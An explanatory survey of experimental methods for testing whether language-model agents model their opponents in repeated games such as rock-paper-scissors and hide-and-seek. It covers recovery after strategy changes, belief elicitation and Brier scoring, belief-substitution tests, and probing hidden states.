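A dataset can show one opponent following another even when no agent played both. Sohail and colleagues had people play three algorithms in succession at rock-paper-scissors, but each GPT-5 agent played only one. For part of the analysis, the researchers joined separate 40-round GPT-5 games into 120-round records. GPT-5's high scores therefore show how well it learned from a fresh start, but don't show how well it recovered from outdated beliefs.

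### When the agent's own play hides the change

The bots in the rock-paper-scissors example reveal their new strategy whatever the agent does, but opponents that react to the agent may not. Suppose an unconditional defector switches to tit-for-tat while the agent is defecting. Tit-for-tat copies the defections, so the two strategies look identical, and even an ideal observer cannot detect the change while the agent keeps defecting.

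The agent can tell an unconditional defector from tit-for-tat by cooperating twice. Against the defector, it loses one point each time. Against tit-for-tat, it loses one point in the first round, but the opponent cooperates in the second and the agent earns 3 points instead of 1. If the agent keeps cooperating, it gains another two points in every later round. An agent that doesn't recover here may therefore have failed to explore, and the experimenter should compare it with an observer that can choose its moves to gain information.

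*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a model that had this problem even though its opponent never changed. The model, an open 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, saw only the last ten rounds. Against tit-for-tat, as those rounds filled with mutual defections, it increasingly mistook its opponent for an unconditional defector and kept defecting. The short memory did not help, because the model's own defections kept producing the same misleading evidence.

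The model also became more confident as matches went on, whether or not it was right. In 94.6% of the rounds where its reasoning ended with the wrong identification of tit-for-tat, it had reached the correct answer earlier. The researchers conclude that the model rarely recovers after committing early to a wrong belief.

### Keeping the opponent and changing the payoffs

The experimenter can also keep the same opponent but change the payoffs. An agent that predicts the opponent's moves can adjust at once, but one that learns only from rewards cannot.

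Suppose that after 50 rounds against the rock bot, the experimenter announces that the rules are reversed, so scissors beats rock, rock beats paper and paper beats scissors. The bot still plays rock 60% of the time. A tally-keeper still expects rock and immediately switches to scissors, which now earns 0.4 a round. The reward learner from the table keeps playing paper for about 50 rounds, losing 0.4 a round, and then tries rock, which only breaks even. Since it remembers scissors as the worst move, it may never discover that scissors is now the best response unless it experiments.

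This test does not rule out a reactive agent that plays whatever beats the opponent's last move. Such an agent can apply the new rules just as quickly, and it still earns 0.16. The experimenter also needs to check which method the agent was using before the change, because immediate adjustment shows only that it can use the record to forecast once it has the new rules. A language model usually has the full history in its prompt, so it could have played by past rewards for 50 rounds and worked out the bot's move frequencies only when it read the new rules.

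Changing the agent's role during a match is a similar test. In a hide-and-seek game, suppose the opponent goes left 70% of the time in both roles. The agent should go left as seeker and right as hider. When it switches from seeker to hider, a forecaster can start going right immediately, while a reward learner keeps going left because that is where it has been winning.

In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi designed a two-player game in which the move with the largest possible payoff is the one equilibrium play uses most in the first role and least in the second. The rewards are therefore more misleading in the second role. When people played each other, those in the second role chose the tempting move too often, and only 15% of them outscored their opponents. Participants kept one role throughout the match, but having the same agent play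 both would show whether it can resist a tempting payoff when its opponent's behaviour makes another move better.

### Carrying an opponent model into a new game

A new game is a larger change, because the agent has no past payoffs for the new moves. Psychologists made this change in an experiment where 52 people played three games of 50 rounds each against the same bot. The games were rock-paper-scissors, a version of it with fire, water and grass, and a game won by choosing a number one higher than the opponent's.

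For some participants, the bot played whatever would beat the person's previous move. For the others, it played the counter to whatever would beat its own previous move. Both bots moved at random 10% of the time. The experimenters looked at rounds 2 to 6, before people could learn much about the new game. The average score per round was 0.06 in rock-paper-scissors, which did not differ significantly from zero, but 0.24 in the fire game and 0.15 in the number game.

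In a second experiment, 50 people played both bots in every game, and a penalty shootout replaced the number game. Early scores in the two new games were again above zero, from 0.19 to 0.36, so people had learned something more general than "play scissors after rock".

Participants may still not have learned how the opponent reasoned. A player can beat the more sophisticated bot by copying its previous move, and the simpler one by choosing the move that the player's own previous move would have beaten. Both rules carry over from rock-paper-scissors to the fire game. All participants also played the games in the same order, so practice could explain some of the improvement. When the researchers fitted models to the choices, reasoning about the opponent best explained the first few rounds of the later games, but reward learning best explained the rest.

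Transfer also depends on the games. *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior* describes people who played the prisoner's dilemma and another game against scripted agents. The researchers looked for turn-taking in the other game as a sign of transfer. It was less common when that game came after the prisoner's dilemma than when it came before (15% versus 19% in one condition).

Abdurahman and colleagues tried a similar transfer with Qwen3-8B. The model rated an opponent in one game, then was given those ratings, with no further updates, to play the same opponent in the other game. Its early choices were better than those of an agent that rated the opponent during the new game, and its later choices were about as good. This is evidence that the model could use a description of the opponent under different payoffs. No condition supplied another opponent's ratings, so it is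 less clear how much of the improvement came from the details of the description.

### Other explanations for slow and fast recovery

An agent can recover slowly even if it models its opponent well. The agent that counts all rounds has an accurate model before the swap and is slow only because it gives old evidence the same weight as new evidence. A long history in a language model's prompt could have the same effect. Showing the language model only recent rounds would test this, although it would also remove any record of earlier opponents.

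Agents may also fail to notice the change. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tested language-model agents in environments whose rules changed. The agents gave identical assessments of the environment before and after the change in 36.3% of eligible episodes, and GPT-6-Luna did so in 65.6%.

Agents that notice a change do not always adapt to it. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks disrupted by unexpected changes. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was different at similar rates, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in 47.1%. In Ye's experiment, telling GPT-5.5 to reuse the tool that had last worked and switch after a failure raised its accuracy score from 0.14 to 0.86. The model could evidently follow changes much better than it did without the instruction.

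Fast recovery does not by itself show that an agent is modelling its opponent, because a general learner recovers too. In *CogJev* (2026), language models repeatedly chose between two options whose values reversed, with no opponent involved. Three of the models chose the better option 37% to 55% of the time in the first five trials after a reversal, and 83% to 91% in trials 15 to 19. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), all but one of the tested models outperformed people on a card-sorting task in which the sorting rule changed without notice.

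Recovery in a game still shows that the agent's play depends on evidence about its opponent, so the objection matters only for the stronger claim that the agent forecasts the opponent's moves. To test that claim, the experimenter can present the same payoffs as three slot machines and show the agent only what its chosen machine paid. In the game, the agent also sees the opponent's move and can work out what the other two choices would have earned. An agent that tallies the opponent's moves can use that information to recover in about 25 rounds, compared with 50 on the slot machines, but an agent that learns only from its own payoffs will take equally long in both versions.

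## How accurate are an agent's stated beliefs about its opponent, and does good play require them?

Experimenters can also ask the agent to forecast its opponent's next move. As the rock bot example showed, an agent can play well even if its forecast is poor. Language models often forecast less accurately than someone who gives the same answer every round, and training that improves their play doesn't always fix this.

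### How to ask

Asking for probabilities is better than asking for a single guess, because an agent that gives the rock bot a 60% chance of playing rock and one that gives it 40% may both guess "rock".

A single guess can also make a sensible move look like a mistake. Suppose the agent expects rock with probability 40%, scissors 38% and paper 22%. If it reports only its best guess, rock, the experimenter will expect it to play paper. But under its full forecast, paper averages 0.40 − 0.38 = 0.02 and rock averages 0.38 − 0.22 = 0.16, so rock is the better move. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes a check that avoids this problem. When a model mentions several possible opponent moves, the check weights them by the model's own phrases about likelihood and tests whether the model's chosen move has the highest expected payoff.

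The experimenter should ask about the agent's beliefs before the agent moves, or in a separate copy of the conversation that doesn't contain the move. Otherwise the agent may state a belief that justifies the move it has just made. A separate copy also keeps the question and answer out of the history from which the agent plays. *MafiaScope* (2026) uses this method in Mafia, a party game about hidden roles.

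But the copy's answer may not be the belief the agent acts on. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three small open models play poker and other games with hidden information, and asked for the move and for a belief about the opponent's hidden state in separate calls. The belief prompt described an unexploitable opponent, while the move prompt did not describe the opponent at all. If a model's move didn't fit its belief, the difference between the prompts could be the reason.

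The copy also needs the same context as the live game. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) tested models on a chess variant in which capturing the royal piece wins and a player can secretly transfer royal status to another piece. Each turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. Asking about isolated positions instead overstated full-game performance by 28.4 points for one model and 41.2 for another.

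### Scoring the answer

The usual measure is the Brier score. In a game with two moves, let *q* be the bot's true probability of going left, *f* the agent's forecast, and *y* the outcome, which is 1 if the bot goes left and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (*f* − *y*)², so lower is better, and its average is

(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the squared error against the true probability, and it is smallest when *f* = *q*. The second comes from the randomness of the bot's move, which no forecaster can remove. To get the best average score, an agent should therefore report what it believes.

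With more than two moves, one adds up the squared differences for each move. Some forecasts for the rock bot then score as follows:

| Forecast for rock, paper and scissors | Squared error against the true probabilities | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0 | 0.560 |
| One third each | 0.107 | 0.667 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.240 | 0.800 |
| Past frequencies after 10 rounds | 0.039 | 0.599 |
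| Past frequencies after 50 rounds | 0.010 | 0.570 |

(The frequencies include one imaginary round of each move, so that they start at one third.)

An experimenter who knows the bot's rule needs far less data. The rule gives the true probability of each move, so the experimenter can calculate exactly how a single forecast compares with one that gives each move a probability of one third. Using only the bot's actual moves, the experimenter would need about 106 rounds for an 80% chance of showing that even a perfect forecast beats the one-third forecast.

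Two useful baselines in the table are a constant forecast, which gives every move the same probability, and the opponent's past move frequencies. Experimenters should score both on the same decisions as the agent.

An agent that fails to beat the constant may still have information about its opponent. An agent that is certain the rock bot will play rock is overconfident, so its error is more than twice the constant's, but it has found the bot's favourite move and will choose the best response. An agent can also model the rock bot without beating past frequencies, because that bot's moves have no other pattern to find. Against a bot whose next move depends on its last one, beating the frequencies shows that the agent has noticed more than how often each move occurs.

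In the study by Kingston and colleagues, the models' stated beliefs were more accurate than a uniform guess but less accurate than those of a player who never updates the starting probabilities. The study measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to turn the stated belief into the correct one. This error averaged 0.25 to 0.29 for the models, 0.34 to 0.35 for a uniform guess, and 0.17 to 0.23 for the player who never updates. The models date from 2024, so these scores do not show how accurate current models are.

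The scoring is also flawed as a measure of opponent modelling, because the "correct" belief was calculated as if the opponent played an equilibrium strategy. One opponent always bet, so its bets revealed nothing about its cards, and an agent that realised this and ignored them would have lost marks.

Newer models' stated beliefs can also be badly wrong. Joshi found that of 62 captured pieces to which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, only one was. Its Brier score at captures (lower is better) was 0.145, compared with 0.020 for assigning equal probabilities to all the opponent's pieces. Captures are a biased sample, since a piece that is easy to take is less likely to be the royal one, but the model should have allowed for that. Four other configurations of recent models showed the same pattern more weakly. A model with such beliefs can still win, so game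 results alone would not reveal the problem.

Another test is whether an agent updates its beliefs correctly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires. For example, seeing rock should triple the odds that the opponent is the rock bot rather than the paper bot. An agent that gave the rock bot a 10% chance should then give it 25%. If the opponent is the rock bot, an agent that does this has updated coherently but still favours the wrong bot.

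### Why forecasts of 0.51 and 0.95 lead to the same move

In hide-and-seek with two hiding places, the seeker scores +1 for choosing the same place as the opponent and −1 otherwise. If the opponent goes left with probability *q*, the seeker averages 2*q* − 1 by going left and 1 − 2*q* by going right. The seeker should therefore go left whenever its forecast of *q* is above 0.5, whether the forecast is 0.51 or 0.99.

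| True probability of left | Forecast | Squared error | Seeker's move | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | Left | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.194 | Left | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.212 | Right | −0.90 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.002 | Right | −0.04 |

Against an opponent that goes left 95% of the time, a forecast of 0.51 is hardly more accurate than a constant 0.5, which has an error of 0.203. An agent that acts on the 0.51 forecast still gets the maximum payoff. Lowering the forecast to 0.49 barely changes the error but changes the payoff from the best possible to the worst. In the last row, the forecast is very accurate but the move is wrong, which lowers the payoff only slightly because the opponent is almost unpredictable.

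An experimenter can change the payoffs so that the seeker's best choice depends on how probable it thinks each outcome is. Suppose a right guess earns 1 point, a wrong guess loses 3, and the seeker may sit out for 0. A seeker that forecasts left with probability 0.95 expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 from going left and should play. A seeker that forecasts left with probability 0.51 expects 0.51 − 0.49 × 3 = −0.96 and should sit out. Playing is now worthwhile only when the probability is above 0.75, so the agent's choice reveals more about its forecast.

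Mistaking one type of opponent for another can be just as harmless. Das and Dube read a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model's reasoning during repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They found that the model usually chose better moves when it identified its opponent correctly, but that against some opponents misidentification made no difference. For instance, a player who mistakes a random opponent for an unconditional defector loses nothing, because always defecting is the best response to both.

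### Asking can change play

A question about the opponent may prompt the agent to think about the opponent. Economists have studied this effect in people, with mixed results.

Rachel Croson reported in 2000 that people contributed less to a shared fund when she also asked what they expected others to contribute. Wilcox and Feltovich, in *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, ran a similar experiment and did not find the effect. They found no fully satisfying explanation in the differences between the two experiments.

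In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2002), 28 people played a two-move game for 60 rounds against a fixed partner. Before each move, players gave probabilities for the partner's choice and could earn up to 10 cents for accuracy under a quadratic rule like the Brier score. The researchers kept this payment small so that partners would not settle into fixed moves just to make forecasting easy.

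About 75% of moves were best responses to the player's own forecast, compared with 50% expected from random choices. Only about 55% were best responses to the frequencies of the partner's past moves. Yet the forecasts were slightly less accurate than those frequencies. Players earned an average of $4.26 for their forecasts and would have earned $4.43 by reporting the frequencies instead.

The players' forecasts varied widely from round to round, which a quadratic scoring rule penalizes heavily. Their forecasts came out ahead under a linear rule, but a linear rule encourages people to exaggerate their confidence.

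Another 26 people played without giving forecasts, and Nyarko and Schotter concluded that asking for forecasts had not significantly changed how people played. However, in one of the two statistical models they fitted to the moves, a joint test rejected the hypothesis of no change (*p* = 0.015). They described this result as a failure to reject.

Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, designed an experiment to make such an effect easier to detect. One player, called the row player, won 19 units if she chose "up" and her partner chose "left", and 1 unit if she chose "down" and her partner chose "right". In the other two cases, the partner won 1 unit. Each pair played 36 rounds under one of three conditions: no question about the partner's next move, an unpaid guess at it, or a statement of its probabilities with payment for accuracy.

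Paying for stated probabilities changed the row players' moves but had no significant effect on those of their partners, who had no unusually large prize to consider. Asking for an unpaid guess had no significant effect on either. The published version, *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs* (2009), adds that the effect of payment appears only in the early rounds.

Rutström and Wilcox also used row players' moves to estimate their initial beliefs. Players who weren't asked about their partners played as if those partners would choose "left" 89% of the time, but the partners actually chose it 40% of the time. For players who were paid to state probabilities, the estimate was 45% and the actual figure was 35%. The 89% estimate is imprecise, but it fits the researchers' explanation that the large prize draws people to "up" until a question makes them consider their partner's likely move. If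 language models respond similarly, a question meant to detect opponent modelling could cause them to start doing it.

The study also found that beliefs estimated from the partner's past moves predicted row players' choices better than their stated forecasts did, which contradicts the idea that stated forecasts are the best guide to what a player believes. *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, similarly found that in 14 games with three moves each, people failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs almost half the time. They seemed to consider the opponent's incentives more carefully when stating beliefs than when playing.

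When the opponent reacts to the player's moves, paying for accurate forecasts can also lead the player to choose moves that make the opponent easier to predict. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) suggests telling people that they will earn the most by treating the game and the forecast as separate tasks, provided the payment rule makes this true. It also suggests that Rutström and Wilcox's result may come from thinking about the question, not from the payment.

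Researchers do not usually pay language models for forecasts, but a forecast made in the same conversation becomes part of the text from which the model produces its move, and can affect that move. The experimenter can measure this effect by running otherwise identical matches with and without the forecast question. The matches without the question are the ones to use for explaining the agent's ordinary play, with forecasts collected from separate copies of the agent.

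### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

Xie and colleagues tested play, forecasts and beliefs separately. Their models played two-option hide-and-seek against six kinds of bot, usually in 20 matches of 50 rounds for each role and bot. Three of the bots are simple:

- a random player that favours one option
- a reward learner
- win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a winning move and changes a losing one

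The other three keep explicit beliefs about the focal agent. A level-zero bot estimates how often the agent chooses each option. A level-one bot treats the agent as a level-zero learner and predicts its choices on that basis. A level-two bot allows that the agent may reason at either of those levels.

The simulator records each bot's probability for its own next move and, for the last three bots, what the bot expects the agent to do. The experimenters can therefore score both the agent's forecast of the bot's move and, for those three, its report of what the bot expects.

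### Structured answers and live play

In one comparison, the models either gave only a move or first described the opponent's strategy, predicted its next move and named the best response. Against the level-two bot, the second format raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9.0 points a match (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1). The estimated gain as seeker was 1.7 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.5).

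Both formats gave GPT-5.4 the same list of possible strategies, so the list does not explain the improvement. But the model played these matches with its reasoning setting turned off, and the longer answer gave it room to reason before choosing. A control in which the model wrote about something else at similar length would show whether thinking about the opponent mattered.

With the same kind of format, Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, scored 26.8 fewer points a match as seeker and 31.9 fewer as hider against a win-stay, lose-shift opponent. This comparison is less reliable because it used older runs that differed in prompt and software, and because one structured prompt asked for the opponent's "hiding action" when the model was the hider.

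This bot also has an unusual weakness that may help explain the fall. A player who simply alternates between the two options wins every round after the first. If the bot has just won, it stays, and the player wins by switching. If the bot has just lost, both switch and the player wins again. This works in both roles, so alternating earns at least 48 of the possible 50 points without any opponent model. Qwen2.5-72B scored exactly 48 against this bot in all 20 matches in one comparison, but averaged −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider against the level-two bot. Asking for a prediction could have disrupted a habit of alternating that happened to work against this bot, although Xie and colleagues did not test this.

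### Better play with poor forecasts

Xie and colleagues also trained several versions of the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The versions had different tests, so it matters which one produced each result:

| Version | Average payoff per match | Forecast error | Error of a constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −13.5 as seeker, −14.4 as hider | 0.168 | 0.052 |
| Fine-tuned to give only a move | +2.3 as seeker, −1.2 as hider | Not measured | Not measured |
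| Fine-tuned to give a structured answer | Higher than before training in both roles | 0.131 | 0.052 |
| Fine-tuned on the bots' true probabilities | Not measured | 0.010 | 0.059 |
| Reinforcement learning on forecasts and consistency | −4.4 | 0.117 | 0.078 |

The payoffs in the first three rows are from matches against the level-two bot, and the payoff in the last row is an average over the three belief-keeping bots. Each error can be compared only with the constant in its own row, because the forecasts come from different sets of histories. The exception is the untrained and structured versions, whose errors can also be compared with each other because their forecasts come from the same histories.

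Fine-tuning on moves improved play in both formats. The training data were 9,600 recorded decisions, each labelled with the best reply to the bot's actual next move. But the forecasts from the version that gave structured answers still had two and a half times the error of a constant forecast. Its reports of what the opponent expected were also less accurate than a constant, with an error of 0.016 compared with 0.011.

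Xie and colleagues measured the structured version's forecasts from the probabilities it assigned to the digits 0 and 1, a format it did not use in live play. They used only six ten-round histories. Overconfidence could explain part of the error, as with the agent that is certain of rock, but probably not all of it, because within matches the forecasts tended to fall when the true probability rose.

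The version trained directly on the bots' probabilities shows that a small model can learn to forecast well when given the opponent's type and settings. Its error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. In a separate test with 30-round matches, its error was 0.022, compared with 0.050 for forecasts based on past frequencies. An earlier comparison showed that its forecasts got much worse without the information about the opponent. Nobody has yet tested whether its better forecasts lead to better live play.

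### Do the reported predictions match the moves?

Structured answers also show whether an agent's move fits its prediction. In one set of matches, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B always played the move it had just named as best. But that move was the right response to its prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions as seeker, compared with 959 of 1,000 as hider.

The model chose the opposite of its prediction 61% of the time as seeker, where that is a mistake, and 96% of the time as hider, where it is correct. Its consistency as hider may come more from a tendency to choose the opposite option than from an understanding of the role.

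A random move is sometimes a best response to an agent's stated belief, so the rate at which the agent's moves fit its beliefs should be compared with chance. Kingston and colleagues found that three models chose a best response to their stated belief in 39% to 53% of decisions, compared with 36% to 38% for random moves. For one of the three models, the rate was no better than chance.

In a small test by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was consistent in all 54 decisions of each format. Perfect consistency doesn't show that the prediction caused the move, since the model could have chosen a move first and then written a prediction to fit it. Consistent predictions can also be inaccurate. The version of Qwen2.5-7B in the last row of the table above was over 99% consistent at each step, but its forecasts were less accurate than a constant forecast and it lost points on average.

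### Giving the agent the opponent's true beliefs

Xie and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5.4 could infer what a bot expected, and whether it could use that information when given it. These tests used recorded histories and a medium reasoning setting, so they do not explain the live scores GPT-5.4 achieved with reasoning turned off.

In 216 decisions from 24 matches, GPT-5.4 was given the history but no description of the opponent. Its reports of what the bot expected had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for a constant guess. Asking for these reports did not reliably improve its forecasts, which had an error of 0.059 with the reports and 0.064 without them. A separately trained predictor achieved 0.019 from the same histories, so they contained enough information for much better forecasts, though the predictor had the advantage of training on the same kinds of bot.

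When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a bot's exact rules, its forecasts were within 0.001 of the true probability in 52 of 54 decisions, so its poor forecasts from the history alone were not simply failures of calculation.

The most informative test changed only the belief GPT-5.4 was given about what the bot expected it to do. GPT-5.4 made each of 54 decisions from six matches three times, using its own earlier estimate, the true value from the simulator, or a value from another match. With its own estimate, it chose the best move in 36 decisions (66.7%). With the true value, it did so in 52 (96.3%), and its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015.

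The true value also reduced the expected loss from bad moves by 0.187 points a round compared with the model's own estimate, and by 0.296 compared with the shuffled values. The shuffled condition shows that the improvement came from the belief being correct, not just from having a number in the prompt. The two differences imply that GPT-5.4's own estimates reduced the loss by about 0.11 points a round compared with shuffled values. Its estimates may therefore have contained some useful information, even though such reports were less accurate than a constant in the larger test.

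An agent can use the true value by following a fixed rule, without much reasoning about minds. If a seeker bot expects the agent to go left, the bot will probably go left, so the agent should go right.

A similar test on a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning gave a different result. Replacing the true beliefs in its prompt with shuffled ones changed 10.3% of its moves, but did not detectably worsen its forecasts or reduce how often it chose the best move. A model can thus respond to a belief in its prompt without benefiting when that belief is correct.

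Xie and colleagues acknowledge that all their results come from one game with two actions, where different beliefs and simple reactive rules can produce the same moves. The belief-substitution test with GPT-5.4 included only six matches, one for each combination of role and belief-keeping bot, so its 54 decisions are not 54 independent observations. In a live match, unlike a recorded one, the agent's move would affect what the bot expected in the next round, and the agent would have to predict a bot that was adapting to its mistakes. Xie and colleagues recommend games in which simple cues look the same for every opponent, but an agent that tracks beliefs would choose different moves from one that follows a reactive rule after informative feedback.

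## Does an agent act on what it knows about its opponent?

An agent can have accurate information about its opponent and still not use it when choosing a move. Language models from 2023 had this problem even against bots that always played the same move. Newer models have this problem less, but it is hard to test for because a model's answers, hidden states or written reasoning can contain information about the opponent that doesn't affect the model's play.

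### Predicting a bot without beating it

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, first released in 2023, Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. People often solve this by taking turns. According to Riemer and colleagues, GPT-4 took turns only when the prompt had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own. It may have been able to predict its partner all along without using the prediction, or it may have made no prediction until the prompt asked for one.

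Riemer and colleagues measured prediction and play separately. They scored literal theory of mind as the share of the opponent's moves that a model predicts correctly, and functional theory of mind as regret, which is how far the model's payoff falls short of a best response's. They also calculated the regret of an imaginary player who always plays the best response to the model's predictions. If that player has much lower regret than the model, the model isn't acting on its predictions.

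In 100-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against bots that each repeat one move, the results were:

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret from acting on the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learner that keeps a table | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

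LLAMA-2 70B got 3.2% of its predictions wrong. Acting on a wrong prediction turns a win into a tie or a loss, which lowers the score by 1 or 2 points, so a player who acted on the model's predictions would score about 0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048 points a round less than a player who always won. The model itself scored 0.971 less, almost as bad as random play, which scores 1.0 less.

Predicting these bots accurately is easy. A program that copies the opponent's last move from the history is right in every round after the first, and language models learn in training to continue repetitive text. The predictions therefore show little about how well the models understood their opponents.

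Riemer and colleagues told LLAMA-3 70B the bot's actual next move, but it still lost 0.238 a round, or 0.153 with an added instruction to maximise its reward. When they then removed the history, it lost 1.275 a round, which is worse than random play, even though the prompt still contained the payoffs and the bot's next move. With the history but without the payoffs, it lost only 0.103. The model apparently relied on the history, perhaps by repeating moves that had won, and made little use of the move it had been told.

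The LLAMA and Mixtral models in these tests are obsolete, so their scores are no guide to what current models do.

### What newer models do

The distilled DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that reasons in writing before it answers, showed the opposite pattern. It played almost perfectly against the repeating bots, but a player who followed its predictions would have lost about seven times as much as the model did.

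Reward learning could explain this result, since repeating a move that has won is the best response to a bot that never changes. A tit-for-tat bot is a better test because it copies the agent's previous move. An agent that keeps repeating a move only ties with it, while one that plays whatever beats its own previous move wins every time. The DeepSeek model lost 0.906 a round against tit-for-tat-style bots and predicted only 38.6% of their moves, compared with 33% for guessing.

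Regret depends only on payoffs, so a reward learner gets full credit against a repeating bot. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter definition of functional theory of mind, under which an agent's behaviour must be consistent with holding models of others, updating them and using them to make decisions. But a reward learner's play against a repeating bot also meets this definition. The stricter definition helps only if the test includes opponents, such as tit-for-tat, against which a reward learner and a forecaster choose different moves.

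In more complicated settings, frontier models still answer questions about others much better than they act. *EnactToM* (2026) tested seven of them on tasks in which simulated agents have to coordinate. On the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of the questions about beliefs correctly but completed only 6.7% of the tasks. For o3, the figures were 52.5% and 5.0%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of discrepancy a "knowing-doing gap". However, a model can fail a long task for many reasons besides ignoring what it knows about others, so these percentages do not show how much the models lost by not using their beliefs.

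The gap is smaller in simple games. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu found that GPT-5.4 mini, a 2026 model, earned about as much in games with two moves as it would have by playing the best response to its stated beliefs.

### Reading the opponent from hidden states

A model may also have information about its opponent that it doesn't report when asked. Sobotka and colleagues looked for such information in the hidden states of three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

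In their main game, the model and a bot each choose A or B. The prompt lists up to 30 rounds of history and the payoffs, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 10. The bot plays A with a fixed probability that the prompt does not include.

The researchers recorded the model's hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers, just before the model named its move. They fitted a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, to estimate the bot's probabilities. They fitted the weights on 2,600 games and tested the probe on 800 others. For comparison, they asked the model to state the bot's probabilities.

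The probe's estimates were more accurate than the model's stated ones. Probes also did better on a game's equilibrium strategies, an opponent's card in a larger version of Kuhn poker, and the identity of the hidden player in a party game called The Chameleon. The models' own answers were better only for the secret word in that party game, where the researchers used a cruder method instead of training a probe.

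This comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on thousands of games labelled with the correct answers, while the models answered without such training.

### What a probe can work out for itself

Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model has computed the bot's bias. Suppose the model's hidden state stores 50 of the rock bot's moves one by one. A probe could add up the stored rocks and output 60%, even if the model never counted them.

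As a control, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the raw history and payoffs, without a language model. It estimated the bot's move frequencies almost as well as the probe for Llama did. The probe's success at this task is therefore weak evidence that Llama had formed its own estimate, and no evidence that Llama used one.

The evidence is stronger for the opponent's type. In another version of the game, the prompt described two possible bots, such as one that plays A 28% of the time and one that plays it 63% of the time, and the probe had to identify which one the model was facing. The raw-history predictor did no better than chance, because identifying the bot requires comparing the history with descriptions that change from game to game, which a linear formula cannot do. The probes for the larger models were right more than 75% of the time, so those models must have done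 at least part of the comparison themselves.

In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30, just before the model's next move became easier to predict in layers 35 to 40. One would expect this order if the model identified its opponent before choosing a move, but it is only a correlation.

### Beliefs that respond less and less

Sobotka and colleagues also measured how well the decoded beliefs followed Bayes' rule as a match went on. Let *b*<sub>*t*</sub> be the probability that the opponent is bot 1, not bot 2, after round *t*. If the opponent plays move *a*, Bayes' rule requires

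log[*b*<sub>*t*</sub> / (1 − *b*<sub>*t*</sub>)] − log[*b*<sub>*t*−1</sub> / (1 − *b*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)] = log[*π*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) / *π*<sub>2</sub>(*a*)],

where *π*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) and *π*<sub>2</sub>(*a*) are the probabilities that each bot plays *a*.

For each round, the researchers compared the changes in Llama's decoded beliefs with the required changes across 800 games. The changes were about the right size in the early rounds but too small later, and by round 10 their correlation with the required changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. The changes are measured on a logarithmic scale, so if beliefs moved only half as far as they should, seeing rock would multiply the odds of the rock bot over the paper bot by √3, or about 1.7, instead of 3.

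The models' stated beliefs deteriorated too. So did those of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though more slowly.

A possible explanation is that the hidden states track the share of each move in the history but not the amount of evidence. One more A can change the share of As by up to a half in round 2 and up to a tenth in round 10, but Bayes' rule gives that A the same weight in both rounds.

### Would acting on the information have paid?

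To estimate what the models lost by not using this information, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the expected payoff of the best response to each decoded belief, without having anyone play it. In about 95% of 1,000 games, the best response would have earned more than the model's own play.

The 95% figure is a poor measure of how badly the models played, because the comparison used the probabilities each model gave to A and B. A model that chose the better move 99% of the time would still fall slightly short of a best response in every game. The researchers found the same pattern when they used only the model's most likely move, but the size of the loss is more informative than how often it occurs.

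Llama scored 34 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the best response to the bot's true probabilities scores 100. The best response to Llama's decoded beliefs would have scored about 97.

However, most of this shortfall has little to do with the opponent. When payoffs are random, one move is better than the other whatever the bot does in half of all games. Suppose a player ignores the history and always picks the move with the higher average payoff. Averaging over all payoffs and bots of this kind gives:

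| Player | Points per round above random play | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | About 0.46 | 34 |
| Ignores the history and compares average payoffs | 1.17 | 87 |
| Best response to the bot's true probabilities | 1.35 | 100 |

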